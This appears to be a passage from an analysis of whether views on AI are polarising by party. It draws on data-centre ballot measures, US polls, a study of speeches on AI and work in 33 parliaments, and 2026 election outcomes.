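Voters restricted data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to a count in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Just over half the measures were in Ohio. Some banned construction, but others only paused it, limited energy use or advised officials to act. Other counts differ because trackers included different measures and some results came in late.

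These votes are poor evidence of people's views on catastrophic risk because most people had other reasons to oppose the buildings. In the August poll, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the price of electricity and other utilities. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry. Someone who thinks AI is useless has a good reason to reject a noisy building that runs it, while a person who fears superintelligence might see little point in a local ban if the company can build in the next state.

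Views on AI and on local data centres are still related. CBS News found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to oppose a local data centre, while those who expected it to help were more open to one. A resident worried about water and a resident worried about extinction can therefore join the same campaign and cast the same vote.

Democrats and Republicans are also further apart on data centres than they were on belief in the danger in Politico's poll. In August, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed building data centres in their communities, a gap of 24 points. If voters come to associate AI mainly with data centres, their views on catastrophic risk could split along the same party lines, but the polls don't show that this has happened.

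### Parliaments in other countries

Politicians elsewhere are dividing over AI too, at least when they discuss its effect on work. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected about 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments, including the US Congress, between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for terms related to AI and automation, then used a language model to pick out 5,317 speeches about AI and work. The model classified each speech by whether it described a threat or an opportunity, and what response it proposed. Its judgments of relevance matched a human coder's 98% of the time.

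Radical-left politicians described AI as a threat to work in about nine in ten of the speeches that took a clear view. Conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right politicians described it as an opportunity in 80–86% of theirs and as a threat in about a third (a speech could do both). Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often, and greens mentioned threats more often.

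Politicians' proposals followed the same order. The radical left mostly proposed regulation or restrictions, while parties on the right mostly proposed investment and wider use of AI. Speeches that described a threat usually called for regulation, and those that described an opportunity usually called for investment. This could be because politicians choose policies to address the problem they see, or because, as in solution aversion, they describe the problem in a way that supports the policies they already prefer.

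Radical right parties mostly talked about AI as other conservatives did. This was surprising because earlier research had found that workers at risk from automation were more likely to vote for these parties, which gave the parties a reason to campaign against AI. The similarity supports the absorption view, in which a new issue becomes part of an older division between left and right.

Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties of the same type, in the same country and year, to describe AI as an opportunity, and less likely to describe it as a threat. This fits the American polls, in which Republicans were more worried under Biden and Democrats under Trump. Some of the apparent ideological divide may therefore reverse when the government changes.

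None of this is direct evidence about views on catastrophic risk, because a politician can fear for workers' jobs and still think superintelligence is absurd. AI and work is also still a small issue, accounting for well under 1% of all speeches even in 2026.

### Which signs of hardening are present?

The first sign, a partisan gap that persists after new evidence, hasn't clearly appeared. Events in 2026, including the Hugging Face intrusion, gave people much new evidence, but no pollster has published answers by party to the same question about catastrophe asked before and after them. In the best repeated survey, officials in both parties became more favourable to regulation after ChatGPT, and the gap between them halved instead of persisting. But that was in 2023, and the Fox News figures don't rule out that voters have moved apart since.

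There is no good evidence on whether better-informed partisans disagree more about AI risk. To find out, researchers would have to test people's knowledge of AI and compare the partisan gap among those who know a lot with the gap among those who know little. Eichen and colleagues controlled for education, but this removes only its average effect and doesn't show whether the partisan gap widens with education.

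Democrats have begun to face penalties for dissent, but over ties to the AI industry rather than doubts about a catastrophe. Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money politically toxic. It helped defeat Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and gave $300,000 to support the woman who beat him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future, distanced himself from it in October.

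Republican dissenters have suffered less. Voters elected Donalds governor of Florida after he endorsed state AI rules, and both AI networks had run advertisements for him. Abbott and Paxton lost, but to Democrats who accused Republicans of being too friendly to data centres, so their defeats give other Republicans no reason to avoid restricting the centres. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the message about beating China hadn't worked where the party most needed it to.

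Voters also don't seem attached to a party position on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on the issue. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party would handle it better, and roughly three in ten in each party said neither would.
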